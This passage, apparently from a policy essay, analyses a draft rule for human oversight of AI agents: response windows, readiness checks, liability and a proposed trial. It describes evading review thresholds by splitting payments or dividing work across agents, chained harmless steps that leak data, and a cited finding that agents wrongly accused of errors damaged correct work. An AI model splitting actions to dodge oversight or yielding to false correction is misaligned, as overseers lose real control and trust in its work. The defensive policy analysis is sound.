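The readiness check in clause 4 is meant to catch people who approve by habit, but it could become surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. The recorder in cars is a partial model for avoiding this, because it has to store only that the driver was unavailable, not a video of them. An agent's log could similarly record only that the overseer opened the invoices, and the rule could bar employers from using the log to decide pay or discipline.

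Overseers could still open the invoices and ignore them, so employers also need to plant errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what people catch when they have enough time and resources. The difference would help show whether the window is too short or the workload too heavy.

### Splitting actions to avoid the rule

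If a payment of €50,000 triggers a response window, a company could set up its agent to send ten payments of €5,000 instead. Under the draft, linked actions count together, so the agent would have to add up its payments to the same recipient over, say, a week. Some unrelated payments would then trigger a review, but this is less harmful than leaving the loophole open.

Linked actions can also differ in kind. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message outside the company. Each step may be harmless alone, but together they could leak confidential data.

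Waghmare and Sufi's main policy accounts for earlier steps in this way. It stopped 11 more of the 29 attack actions than a simple policy of asking before any change, with only nine more requests over the 1,209 harmless runs. It stopped all 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result might not apply to other kinds of splitting. A company could also divide the work between several agents, which an auditor could detect only if the agents' logs were linked.

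### When software reviews better than people

Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so requiring human review of everything could make agents less safe. People can also introduce errors. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that when a user wrongly accused an agent of making a mistake, the agent often damaged work that had been correct. An automated gate that blocked the next irreversible action after detecting a failure cut two measures of this damage by about 74%.

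The draft should therefore let a developer replace human review with an automated check for a particular type of action, if tests show that the check catches more errors than human review does without blocking too much useful work. The check would need testing after every update, including by people trying to fool it.

People would still answer the questions that only they can, such as whether two accounts belong to the same customer. They would have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

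### Who takes the blame

A response window could make overseers responsible for failures they had no real chance of preventing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses this problem using Elish's (2019) term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails. Its examples include the Uber operator in Tempe and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A hospital might likewise blame a nurse for not catching a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

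Giving the overseer fewer choices doesn't automatically shift blame to the developer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people to oversee an AI system that offered them six, four, two or one intervention options. The number of options didn't change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were.

The law would therefore need to assign responsibility explicitly. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if nobody was careless. Its argument also favours records made by the system around the agent over the agent's own account of its actions, which supports clause 6.

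Strict liability could discourage small companies from using agents at all. A more limited rule would protect overseers whenever they had a shorter window, less information or a heavier workload than the developer had tested. If the developer tested a ten-minute window with one agent and the employer assigned an overseer twelve agents, the employer would be responsible for the errors the overseer missed. An overseer who knowingly approved a fraudulent payment would still be responsible for it.

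The draft also avoids one difficulty with British law on self-driving cars, under which responsibility passes to the user when the time runs out. Under the draft, the agent doesn't act if an overseer misses the deadline, so there is no new harmful action to blame the overseer for.

### A trial that could settle it

The replies above depend on whether people make better decisions when they have a guaranteed window, which a randomised trial could test. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide a starting point in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Each time an agent proposed an action, their software randomly sent it for review or carried it out directly, and they compared how the tasks turned out. In simulated customer service, review improved the results for several kinds of order-handling action, but in another set of tests the effect varied between agents and tasks.

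A trial of response windows could randomly give employees 30 seconds, two minutes, ten minutes or no time limit to respond to requests from AI agents doing their company's work. Researchers would plant a few harmful requests among the real ones. To test the readiness check, half of each group would also have to answer a question about each request before approving it.

The researchers would have to count unanswered requests separately. Under the draft, an agent refuses to act when time runs out, so a 30-second window would stop many harmful actions, and many useful ones, just because nobody had replied. A better measure is how often people who do answer reject harmful requests and approve harmless ones, alongside the number of time-outs and the total delay.

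The rejection rate in Anthropic's experiment was 13.6%. With one planted error per person, the trial would need about 190 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from that rate to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would need about 760 people, fewer than Anthropic tested. Detecting an effect of the attention question within each group would take more people.

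Sawarni and colleagues' method assumes that reviewing one task doesn't affect another, but when one person oversees twelve agents, a longer review for one agent delays the rest. The trial should therefore assign whole teams to a window length. It would then need a larger sample, because people on the same team tend to be similar. It should also run for several months, since people may use a ten-minute window carefully in the first week but approve everything within seconds by the tenth week.

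If overseers given ten minutes judged requests no better than overseers given 30 seconds, and timed out at least as often, there would be little reason to require the longer window. Requiring the agent to stop when nobody answers could still be worthwhile, because that protection doesn't depend on how well people use their time.
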